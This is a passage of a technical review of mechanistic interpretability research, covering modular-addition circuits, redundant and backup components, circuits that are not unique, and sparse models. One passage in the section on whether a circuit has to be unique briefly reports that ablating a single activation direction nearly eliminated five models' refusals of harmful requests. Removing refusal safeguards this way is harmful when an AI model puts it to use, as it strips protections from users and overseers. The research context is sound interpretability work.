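The phases don't have to be evenly spaced. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, October 2026) gave each ReLU neuron two independent random phases, one for each input, and set its output phase to their sum. On average, such a neuron adds about 0.135 · cos(ω(a + b − c)) to the score. As the number of neurons grows, the errors average out, and the paper proved that the probability of a correct answer on any given pair tends to 1, even if all the neurons have the same frequency.

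The proof concerns weights set by hand, and its guarantee is very loose. For p = 59 and one frequency, it guarantees 99% accuracy only with more than a billion neurons. Treating the errors as roughly normally distributed gives an estimate of about 30,000. If the neurons have random frequencies as well as random phases, this estimate falls to a few hundred, because the right answer then leads the others by much more.

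### Clock and pizza

Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks can combine the two circles in different ways. They called Nanda and colleagues' version the clock, because it adds the angles of a and b as if turning a clock hand. Their alternative, the pizza, averages the two points instead. The midpoint lies in the direction of half the summed angle, and doubling that angle gives the answer. But the midpoint moves towards the centre when a and b are far apart on the circle, so the scores get smaller:

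- clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)
- pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The algorithm a network learned depended on the training settings, and some networks contained both (the next section discusses whether a behaviour has a unique circuit). McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of a single, more general algorithm. In their account, each neuron is active for a group of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the groups for different frequencies overlap at the right answer. This is similar to finding a whole number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10.

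Both descriptions can be correct, since McCracken and colleagues describe the computation more abstractly. Someone who wants to predict the effect of changing a weight still needs to know which version the network uses.

### The learning rule changes the size of the circuit

The task doesn't determine how many neurons or frequencies a network uses. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition with p = 31. They varied the learning rule, which computes a signal for each neuron and turns it into weight changes. With ordinary gradients and the Adam optimiser, the networks needed, on average, the strongest 6.7 of the 15 available frequencies to keep 95% of their test accuracy. They needed 9.3 with deep feedback control, which computes the signal differently.

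The difference in neurons was larger. Sager and colleagues calculated how many equally strong neurons would match the spread of output weights in the first hidden layer. This effective number was about 154 under the ordinary rule and 235 under deep feedback control. They then kept the ordinary rule but rescaled the gradients of the input weights to be the same size for every neuron. The effective number rose to 254, while average test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. In networks of width 2,048, the same change raised the effective number from 332 to 2,046.

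Output weights can exaggerate how many neurons matter. When Sager and colleagues instead removed each neuron in turn and measured the change in the correct answer's score, the effective number of neurons rose from about 108 to 205, a substantial increase but smaller than the one based on output weights.

The balance between each neuron's gradient and weight decay determined how many neurons the circuit used. In the ordinary set-up, Adam rescales the sum of the two. If a neuron has a small gradient, decay makes up most of its step, so the neuron shrinks. Sager and colleagues found that adjusting only the decay for each neuron spread the computation as widely as equalising the gradients. When they equalised the gradients but kept each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay unchanged, the circuit stayed small. The circuit shrank during the delay before generalisation and hardly changed in size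 afterwards.

The form of the penalty can matter too. Pearce and colleagues penalised the absolute values of the weights in their task with thirty binary digits, because the usual penalty on squared weights left redundant neurons.

Sager and colleagues conclude that all their generalising networks used the same wave-based algorithm. Their evidence is weaker than Nanda and colleagues' evidence about a single network. The fitted formula explained 57% of the variation in scores under the ordinary rule and 42% with equalised gradients, but in both cases it gave the right answer for every test pair on its own. The unexplained parts also had little in common between runs, which suggests they were not a second shared algorithm.

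The learning rule also affected how many neurons were left after pruning. At width 2,048, removing neurons one at a time while keeping accuracy above 95% left between 33 and 98 neurons under the ordinary rule, and between 138 and 229 with equalised gradients. A small circuit found by pruning may therefore reflect the optimiser as much as the task. Small circuits do have a practical advantage. A network with many nearly unused neurons learned subtraction in 640 passes through the data, largely because it could recruit those neurons, while a network that used all its neurons took 1,540.

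### Why this network was readable

Researchers could describe these computations, which involved hundreds of neurons, because the neurons all follow one formula. In the network with p = 23, each neuron has 23 input weights (shared by a and b) and 23 output weights, so the 512 neurons have 23,552 weights in total. A frequency, a phase and two strengths describe each neuron almost completely. The strengths are similar and the phases are evenly spread, so a few sentences can describe the whole layer.

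McCracken and colleagues found that neurons in narrower networks often had a weak second frequency, which became rarer as the layers got wider. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* shows that a neuron trained alone may not settle on a single frequency.

The formula comes from a symmetry of the task. Adding 1 to either input always moves the answer one step around the circle. This shift changes only a wave's phase, not its frequency. Wang and colleagues derived the waves from this property of the training data. For XOR applied bit by bit to six-bit numbers, the same method predicts patterns of +1 and −1 that depend on the parity of some of the bits, and trained networks developed such patterns. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports single frequencies and evenly spread phases in a network that added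 two pairs of numbers, summing the first numbers modulo 3 and the second numbers modulo 5.

It also helped that the task has only 3,481 possible inputs for p = 59, so researchers can test a formula against the network's scores on every one. The task's exact symmetry made the Fourier transform, which breaks any list of weights into waves, the right tool. Each neuron looks different in the raw weights, and the formula becomes obvious only after this transformation. Most tasks have neither an exact symmetry nor a complete list of inputs to check.

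## From 2022: one behaviour, several circuits

Most behaviours of language models have no known formula like the one for modular addition, so researchers look for the responsible circuit by ablating components and watching how the output changes. This works only if ablating an important component makes the output worse. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified three components of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, that seemed to write the answer to a simple language task. But when they ablated all three, the right answer's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%.

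### Two duplicates

Suppose two identical neurons each add 5 points to the score of the right answer, and the best wrong answer has 3 points.

| Neurons left on | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 10 | 3 | right |
| either one | 5 | 3 | right |
| neither | 0 | 3 | wrong |

If an investigator ablates one neuron at a time, the network still answers correctly both times, so the investigator may conclude that neither neuron matters. Someone who looks for the smallest part of the network that still answers correctly will find one neuron and may mistake it for the whole circuit.

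A single duplicate neuron passes a faithfulness test that checks only answers. A test that checks scores is stricter, and gives the neuron a faithfulness of 0.5 because it supplies only 5 of the 10 points. The neuron fails the simple completeness test, because the other duplicate still produces the right answer after it is removed.

Even so, an incomplete circuit can pass the simple test. Suppose a third neuron detects the right answer and feeds both duplicates. A circuit made of this detector and one duplicate leaves out the other duplicate, but removing that circuit still destroys the behaviour, because the remaining duplicate doesn't work without the detector.

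Wang and colleagues therefore use a stronger definition. Write F for the average lead of the right answer, M for the full model and C for the circuit. For every set K of components in C, the gap

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In other words, the circuit and the model should react alike to the same damage. If K is the one duplicate in the circuit, the circuit loses its answer and the model keeps it, so the gap is large.

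### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues chose the task of completing sentences such as "When Anna and Tom met at the park, Tom threw the ball to". The answer is the name that occurs only once, here Anna. GPT-2 small scored the right name higher than the other 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 points.

Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that copy information from earlier words to later positions. Some heads detect the repeated name. Others steer the "name movers", the heads that copy a name to the output, away from the repeated name so that they copy the remaining one.

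To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated and keeps what all the sentences have in common. Setting heads to zero had given noisier results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant.

Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers and found that other heads took over the copying. They called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Before the ablation, only four of these behaved much like name movers. Two others copied both names equally, and two favoured the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

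Measuring faithfulness did not reveal the problem, because the less complete circuit scored slightly better. The 26-head circuit reproduced 87% of the model's lead, missing it by 0.46 points. A simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads and two heads that push against the right answer, missed it by only 0.1.

The stronger completeness test distinguished the two circuits, but it also showed that even the larger one left out something important. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or whole classes such as the name movers, the larger circuit and the model responded similarly. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and a step-by-step search for the most damaging ones found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09 points, 87% of the model's full lead.

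### How much is real compensation

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair in GPT-2 came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

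"The Hydra Effect" tested a language model on 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, it compared what the layer added directly to the answer's score with how far the score fell when the layer was ablated. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, even though ablating a layer can also disrupt later ones and so should make the fall at least as large. At the middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost score.

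Part of this was real takeover, in which a later attention layer increased its own contribution. But the model's later layers of ordinary neurons also tend to lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 points and a later layer subtracts 60% of whatever it receives, leaving a net contribution of 4 points. Ablating the attention layer then lowers the score by 4 points instead of 10, so 60% of the loss seems to have been repaired, although no other component has taken over.

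McGrath and colleagues do not divide the 70% between these two effects. Takeover played a larger part when they ablated earlier layers. At layer 23 of 32, where the response followed the loss most closely, nearly all of that response came from reduced suppression.

The way an ablation is done can also create apparent repair. McGrath and colleagues replaced each layer's output with its output on other prompts, so the 70% can't be a side effect of setting outputs to unnatural zeros. Another possible source is the final normalisation step, in which the model divides its internal totals by their overall size. Suppose these totals are 3 and 4, and only the first counts towards the answer. Their overall size is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the answer's score is 3/5 = 0.6. Ablating a component that added 1 to each total leaves 2 and 3, and the score becomes 2/√13, or about 0.55. The component supplied a third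 of the answer's total, but the score falls by only 8%. McGrath and colleagues give no separate figure for this effect, so real takeover accounts for an unknown part of the 70%.

### Counting every circuit for XOR

Backup heads appear only after an ablation. A different problem arises if several circuits pass the same tests in an undamaged network. Méloux and colleagues looked for such circuits in networks small enough to count every one of these circuits.

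One of these networks learned XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in it by deleting all neurons and connections outside that circuit. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They also found about 536 ways to read each of these as a set of logic gates, or 45,543 in total.

Even a one-neuron circuit can have several interpretations. The first neuron in the hand-written XOR network counts how many inputs are 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. To read it as a logic gate, we have to divide these values into "off" and "on". The neuron computes OR if we treat both 1 and 2 as on, and AND if we treat only 2 as on. Part of the ambiguity therefore comes from describing a counter as a logic gate.

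The figure of 85 may also overstate the number of different mechanisms, because the test required only correct answers. If six other connections make no difference to a working circuit's answers, adding any combination of them, or none, gives 64 working circuits but not 64 different mechanisms. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove these variants, but Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

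The researchers also tried the opposite approach, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that behave like its steps, even when they changed the neurons' values. Two different algorithms for XOR passed this test perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

Extra width made the ambiguity worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, although the count left out the densest circuits. No network had exactly one reading. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer readings, at least up to four gates, which suggests that spare capacity causes some of the ambiguity.

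### Two circuits with little in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2 on the two-name task. They trained an on/off switch for each of the roughly 32,500 connections between components, with a penalty for every connection left on. Then they repeated the search with an extra penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, about twice as many as expected by chance. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit scored the right name higher every time. Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits differ from backup heads because they coexist in the normal model, whereas backup heads appear only after damage.

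I doubt this because of the paper's own completeness figures. Removing the first circuit lowered the model's accuracy to 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. If the second circuit did the task independently in the normal model, it should have kept doing it after the first was removed.

The 96 shared connections may be crucial, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the model is switched off. As the section on lottery tickets described, a search that can delete anything can find working subnetworks even in a random network, so a circuit that works alone may not be one that the model uses.

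### The same accuracy, different sizes

Two studies from November 2026 tested every subset of a chosen group of components. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) began with 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and pass their hidden values to the next step. Each had six hidden units and learned running parity, which meant reporting after every binary digit whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 were 100% accurate.

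To find the units that carried the parity, He et al. ran a network on two different beginnings of a sequence, copied the values of some units from one run into the other, and let the network continue. If the output then followed the parity of the run that supplied the values, those units had carried it. Although the networks only had to store "odd" or "even", the smallest set of units that achieved this more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

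He and colleagues then did the same with attention heads on the two-name task. They used GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that another group had trained from different random starts. For each model, they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of sentences. The table gives the success rate of the best subset of each size.

| Heads copied | GPT-2 small | Five other models |
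|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% | 29.0–47.7% |
| 2 | 46.6% | 90.5–97.5% |
| 3 | 90.5% | 99.0–99.9% |

With a threshold of 90%, GPT-2 small needs three heads and the other five models need two, though the three in GPT-2 small only just pass. With a threshold of 95%, GPT-2 small needs four heads and the others need two or three. The other five were also trained on different data with a different recipe, so the differences among them are better evidence that the random start matters.

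All three heads in GPT-2 small's smallest set are among the four that Wang and colleagues had found to steer the name movers, and none is itself a name mover. This makes sense because the test changes which name is repeated, and the steering heads pass that information on.

These results show that equally accurate networks can have different circuits, but not that one network can have several minimal circuits. In each of the six language models, only one set of the smallest size, drawn from the 14 heads, passed the 90% threshold. This does not contradict Chen and colleagues, because they asked which connections can do the whole task alone, whereas He and colleagues asked which heads carry one piece of information while the rest of the model runs normally.

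### Every subset of twelve neurons

The other November study, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), started from a demonstration in which the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a language model. The model then answered "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Yavuz selected his own groups of twelve neurons in smaller models, rather than testing Goodfire's 18, and measured all 4,096 subsets of each group.

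In the first experiment, a model chose between two capital cities. Setting the twelve selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on rephrased and new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons would look like a circuit for capitals.

But when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the lead hardly changed. Their values were nearly the same for every question, typically differing by 0.12 from an average of about 2.5. The answer depended on these neurons being on, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital. The two ablations gave different results because zeroing a neuron removes its constant part as well as its information, while swapping in values from similar questions removes only the information.

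The second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz recorded the neurons' values on the question about the first step, whose answer is Simba, and copied them into the model as it processed the two-step question. In three models, this made the first-step answer score higher than the correct one in 28 of 32 cases. Copying the values of random neurons never had this effect.

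Changing the model's preferred answer rarely required the whole group. The smallest subset that changed it had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened much more often when the model's original lead was small (13 of 15 cases) than when it was large (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large after seeing some of the results.

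Arithmetic may explain much of this pattern. Suppose each of the twelve neurons can shift the lead by 1 point. Any four neurons can then overturn a lead of 3.5 points, and the twelve can be split into three separate groups of four. Overturning a lead of 6.5 points takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven out of twelve must overlap. Whether a circuit looks unique can therefore depend on how confident the model was, even if the neurons do the same thing in both cases. The effects in Yavuz's second experiment were close enough to additive to make this explanation plausible.

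### Does a circuit have to be unique?

Testing components in groups catches redundancy that single ablations miss. Removing both duplicates at once shows that they matter, and the completeness test of Wang and colleagues extends this to larger circuits. But the number of groups rises steeply with group size. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, all of which He and colleagues tested, and 487,344 trios. To keep the work manageable, both November studies first drew up a short list, mainly from the effects of single components. A component that matters only in combination with others may be left off this list. Group tests also don't show what each member contributes. In modular addition, for example, neurons of the same frequency correct one another's errors rather than acting as spare copies.

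Another response is to treat different circuits as versions of one mechanism, as McCracken and colleagues did with the clock and the pizza. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test of whether two models share a mechanism that doesn't require describing the mechanism first. They create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism unchanged. If a model's internal activity resembles that of the other model's variants about as closely as that of its own variants, they count the two mechanisms as equivalent.

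The method was tested on 600 small transformers that used six known algorithms to decide whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four algorithms based on sorting had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another, but only 0.01 to the two based on counting. On the task with the two names, models in the GPT-2 family resembled one another far more than they resembled those in the Pythia family, consistent with earlier circuit studies.

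This could save a lot of work if an explanation of a small model also applies to a large one, but someone still has to find that explanation. The method also relies on knowing which components lie outside the circuit. If the identified circuit is incomplete, altering the "unimportant" components could change the mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the behaviour. In an example of control by He and colleagues, five language models refused between 65% and 91% of a set of harmful requests. Removing a single direction, a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons, reduced this to at most 1.4%, and nobody had to show that the direction was the only possible explanation.

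The pragmatic view is incomplete for prediction, because two circuits can agree on every input researchers have tested and disagree on a new one, and their past success gives no reason to prefer either. For control, researchers need only one sufficient circuit to produce a behaviour, but to remove it reliably they have to find every part that could produce it. Removal therefore still requires a complete explanation, even if that explanation need not be unique.

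## 2025: training networks to have small circuits

Ordinary training only minimises loss, and a network can often reach the same loss with a small circuit or a large one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) therefore trained language models at OpenAI in which most of the weights were exactly zero. They found circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models. Other researchers keep ordinary training and try to undo the spread of computation across the network afterwards.

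An earlier toy experiment had suggested that networks could be made easier to interpret with little loss of performance. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to recover 512 features from 64 numbers. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss, but the number of neurons that responded to a single feature varied widely. At the highest rate, 503 features had one such neuron each and five had two. The neurons in each pair differed, and together they helped the network tell a real feature from interference. Starting the neurons with negative biases led to similar solutions at every learning rate.

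Layers with more neurons also had more single-feature neurons, but needed more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by making the networks sparse, but their simple attempts raised the loss considerably.

### Holding most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code. In a transformer, each token (a short piece of text) has a list of numbers called residual channels, which every layer reads from and adds to. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, they lowered the number of weights kept, until the sparsest models had about one in a thousand left. A weight set to zero still receives updates, so it can return if an update makes it large enough.

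Limiting the number of weights has a different effect from penalising their energy. Splitting a neuron into copies need not raise the weight energy, but it does use more connections. If a neuron has five connections, two copies have ten, and the extra five have to come from elsewhere in the model. A weight of 0.01 also counts as much towards the limit as a weight of 10.

To compare circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. They gave each node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes a residual channel) an on/off switch, and trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes on as possible. Nodes that were off stayed at their average value over the training text. The standard target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about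 86%.

The main measure of a circuit's size was its number of edges, the nonzero weights between its nodes. The sixteenfold difference in circuit size between the sparse and dense models held at every task loss the researchers tried. The two models had about the same loss on code in general.

A fourfold reduction in nodes could produce this sixteenfold reduction in edges, so the sparse circuits may not have used as few as a sixteenth of the neurons. For example, 40 nodes in a dense model that each connect to 40 others have 1,600 edges, while 10 nodes each connected to 10 others have 100. Fewer edges still make a circuit easier to read, because each edge is a connection that somebody has to explain.

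Ablating only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits passed a simple completeness test as well as a faithfulness test. But holding the other nodes at their averages is a fairly lenient test. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much harder to get good results when they gave these nodes values from randomly chosen text, so a circuit may depend on the rest of the model staying close to its average state.

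### How the model closes a string

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in three steps:

1. In the first layer of neurons, a "detector" neuron becomes positive on either kind of opening mark. A "classifier" neuron becomes positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
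2. An attention head in a later layer compares a query at the current position with a key at each earlier position. The detector supplies the key and the query is nearly constant, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the classifier's value from the opening mark to the current position. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value favours a single one.

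The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The others may matter on different text. Fixing the query at a constant value on all training text raised the loss about 18% as much as removing the head's output did, so the query carries some information on other text that this task doesn't require.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two open brackets give 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They could also make it add an extra bracket to a simple list by putting unmatched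 brackets in a comment beforehand. These successful predictions are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

The sparse model still contained duplication, because a second attention layer did much the same counting as the first. Gao and colleagues removed the second layer and scaled up the first layer's output to get their simple description.

### More neurons without more connections

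Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser at a fixed model size shrank the circuits but raised the loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrank the circuits and lowered the loss. Schoots and colleagues had found that wider networks needed more weights under ordinary training. The two results are compatible because widening an ordinary network adds connections along with neurons, while in Gao and colleagues' models each neuron had fewer connections as the model grew. Having many neurons therefore does not by itself make circuits large. Training on more text generally lowered the loss but made the circuits larger.

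Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, examined the same distinction in small networks. In one task, 32 binary inputs form eight groups of four, and the answer is yes if all the inputs in at least one group are 1. On plain binary inputs, eight neurons are enough, because each can detect one group:

relu(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3)

Yet a trained network with eight neurons was only 78.7% accurate. Some of its neurons had mixed several groups, which can cause errors. For example, relu(x₁ + … + x₈ − 3) gives 1 when the first group is complete, but also when the first two groups have only two ones each.

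Kong and colleagues replaced each neuron with two and divided its input connections between them. In the example, this gives relu(x₁ + … + x₄ − 3) and relu(x₅ + … + x₈ − 3), each of which responds only to its own complete group. There are still eight input connections, but the new neurons need additional output connections, so the researchers deleted the smallest weights to keep the total number of connections fixed, then continued training. This procedure changes what the network computes, unlike the neuron splitting described earlier, in which every copy keeps all the inputs.

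Accuracy rose to 99.4% when the researchers kept each group's inputs together, and to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random. The second gain may be smaller because random division often breaks up a group. If it halves each neuron's 32 inputs, a given group stays whole in at least one of the 16 new neurons only about 57% of the time.

The benefit usually shrank when the original network had more neurons. Kong and colleagues also found improvements in image classifiers, but left transformers to future work. They attribute the benefit to features interfering less when they share fewer neurons. But the original eight neurons were already enough for the plain version of the task, so this also looks like another case in which a network was large enough but hard to train.

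### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up these blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose units. Gao and colleagues think some of the inefficiency is avoidable, but they do not expect models of this kind to ever match the most capable dense ones. They also found it difficult to keep circuits readable in models with more than a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

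### Limiting activity instead of connections

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) left the weights dense and limited how many neurons could be active. The main model, trained on simple children's stories, has five layers with 8,192 neurons each, and only the eight most active neurons in a layer pass on their values at each token. In the experiments, making a layer about 2.3 times as wide could make up for reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight.

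To measure how readable the neurons were, they had another language model describe each neuron from the text that activated it most, then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were 86.6% accurate for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for guessing. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 66.7%, so most of the improvement came from the limit on activity, not the extra neurons.

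They then looked for a circuit behind each of 16 predictions, such as "eat" after a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, they set every other neuron to zero and calculated what share of the predicted word's original probability remained. In 15 cases, the circuit reached 95% faithfulness with 50 neurons or fewer, and the median for those cases was 12 neurons. The last column of the table shows how much of the original probability remained when they removed the circuit and kept the other neurons.

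| Predicted word | Neurons needed for 95% faithfulness | Share of probability left after removal |
|---|---|---|
| table | 19 | 1% |
| better | 10 | 4% |
| eat | 11 | 20% |
| read | 10 | 60% |
| treasure | 12 | 61% |
| mirror | 3 | 91% |

For "mirror" and "read", removing circuits of up to 50 neurons never reduced the probability to a fifth of its original value. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign of redundant pathways, so a network with limited activity can still have several ways to reach the same answer.

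But both tests are hard to interpret because the probabilities are close to 100%. The full model gave "mirror" odds of about 1,000 to 1, the three-neuron circuit alone gave it about 24 to 1, and the model without the circuit gave it about 9 to 1. The three neurons were therefore far from the whole mechanism, but they mattered more than the 91% suggests.

The design also makes small circuits more likely. At most 40 of the model's 40,960 neurons can be active at any one token, and each circuit has to explain only one prediction. Removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect on the prediction "eat", but this means little because, with so few neurons active, most of those 11 were probably inactive.

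### Do sparse models explain dense ones?

A network trained to be readable may solve its tasks differently from an ordinary network. Equally accurate networks can use different circuits even when only their random initialisation differs, so a change as large as removing 99.9% of the weights could easily lead to a different mechanism.

Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that sparse and dense models are related. Both kinds do poorly on the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different starting points. This is weak evidence, because a token may be hard to predict for any model, whatever its mechanism. It is more persuasive that dense models of similar ability also made errors on long nested lists, a weakness the researchers had inferred from the sparse circuit. A different mechanism could still have the same weakness, for example if it also averages over the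 text.

They also tried to connect a sparse model directly to an existing dense one by training the sparse model alongside it. "Bridges" at each layer translated the dense model's activity into the sparse model's and back. The training rewarded accurate translation and required that a computation could begin in one model and finish in the other with little change in the output.

To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed a channel that represents the type of quotation mark so that it indicated a single one. They then used the bridges to apply the corresponding change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A second test made the dense model more likely to end a line with a colon, but the effect was smaller.

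These tests suggest that the dense model represents the type of mark at a corresponding point and uses it to choose its answer. They don't show that it computes this information in the same steps as the sparse model, or with as few connections. Training also pushed the sparse model to match the dense one, so some agreement is unsurprising. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary, and both tests used the same four-layer dense model.

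Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse layers, which had 8,192. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 ordinary neurons, and each ordinary neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. One ordinary neuron mixed features related to body parts, verbs and expressions of time.

The experiment clearly shows that compressing a readable layer into fewer neurons can make it unreadable. But the ordinary layer learned only to copy the sparse one, so the experiment can't show whether dense language models normally contain a hidden sparse network. It also concerns superposition, where neurons are scarce, rather than the redundancy of a network with more neurons than it needs.

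### Merging duplicates

Methods that start from an ordinary network avoid this objection. The most direct way to deal with duplicate neurons is to find the copies and merge them. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to recover a teacher network from students several times as wide. The students were trained only to reproduce the teacher's outputs as exactly as possible.

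A student with zero loss must contain every teacher neuron at least once, possibly with its sign or scale changed. Its other neurons are either extra copies or members of groups whose contributions sum to zero, a constant or a linear function. One student may not be enough to tell which neurons are which, so the method compares several.

Suppose the teacher has neurons A and B. One student has two copies of A, one of B, and two identical neurons C whose output weights cancel. Another has one copy of A, two of B, and a cancelling pair D. A and B appear in both students, while C and D each appear in only one. The method groups similar input weights across all the students, discards groups that do not recur consistently, and merges the remaining copies. If the activation function is smooth and has no special symmetries, adding up the copies' output weights recovers the teacher's neuron. ReLU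 requires further corrections because students can contain the reversed neurons described earlier.

Martinelli and colleagues tested the method on 150 artificial problems of varying difficulty and on trained networks with one or more hidden layers. Students as wide as the teacher got stuck at a high loss, while those four times as wide reliably reached a loss near zero. The successful reconstructions had less than 10% more neurons per layer than the teacher. Extra neurons can therefore help during training even if researchers want a small network at the end.

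The method needs a target that students can copy almost perfectly, and noisy real-world data does not provide one. Researchers can use an existing trained network as the target, but merging will remove only its redundancy. If each of its neurons responds to several unrelated features, the neurons of the smaller copy will too.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, looked for mechanisms that need not correspond to individual neurons. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes all of a network's weights as a sum of parts, each of which can involve many neurons and several layers. It looks for a short description of what the network does on each input by minimising three quantities:

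- the difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights
- the change in the output when only the few most relevant parts are switched on
- the complexity of the parts in use, roughly the number of independent patterns (the rank) in their weight matrices

To choose the relevant parts for an input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output.

In one toy test, a network with 50 ReLU neurons had to compute x + relu(x) separately for each of 100 inputs, few of which were active at once. With only 50 neurons for 100 functions, the network had to share neurons between functions. The method still found 100 parts, each mainly responsible for one function. Switching off half the parts changed the output only slightly, as long as those for the active inputs stayed on. Some parts also contributed to a second function.

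That network had too few neurons, but the complexity measure also suits redundant networks. If fifty neurons have identical input weights, their weight matrix has fifty identical rows and therefore a rank of one, the same as a single neuron's. The method can treat all fifty as one part, whereas pruning would keep some and discard the others.

The original method needed a lot of computation and careful tuning. It also made the parts too small. In a test with five features stored in two numbers, the parts pointed in almost exactly the right directions but had only 89% of the right length. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced these problems by randomly weakening or switching off parts that seem unnecessary and training the output to stay the same. This version avoided the shrinkage and matched the known mechanisms more closely in toy models, and it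 also worked on slightly larger models.

Random tests can miss parts that matter when switched off in a particular combination. Suppose that, of twenty parts judged unnecessary, ten each add 1 to the output and ten each subtract 1. Switching off all twenty changes nothing, and switching off a random half typically changes the output by only about 2. But switching off just the ten positive parts changes it by 10. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore search for the most damaging combination during training. Wang and colleagues' completeness test also searches for harmful subsets, but Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues use the results to improve the parts.

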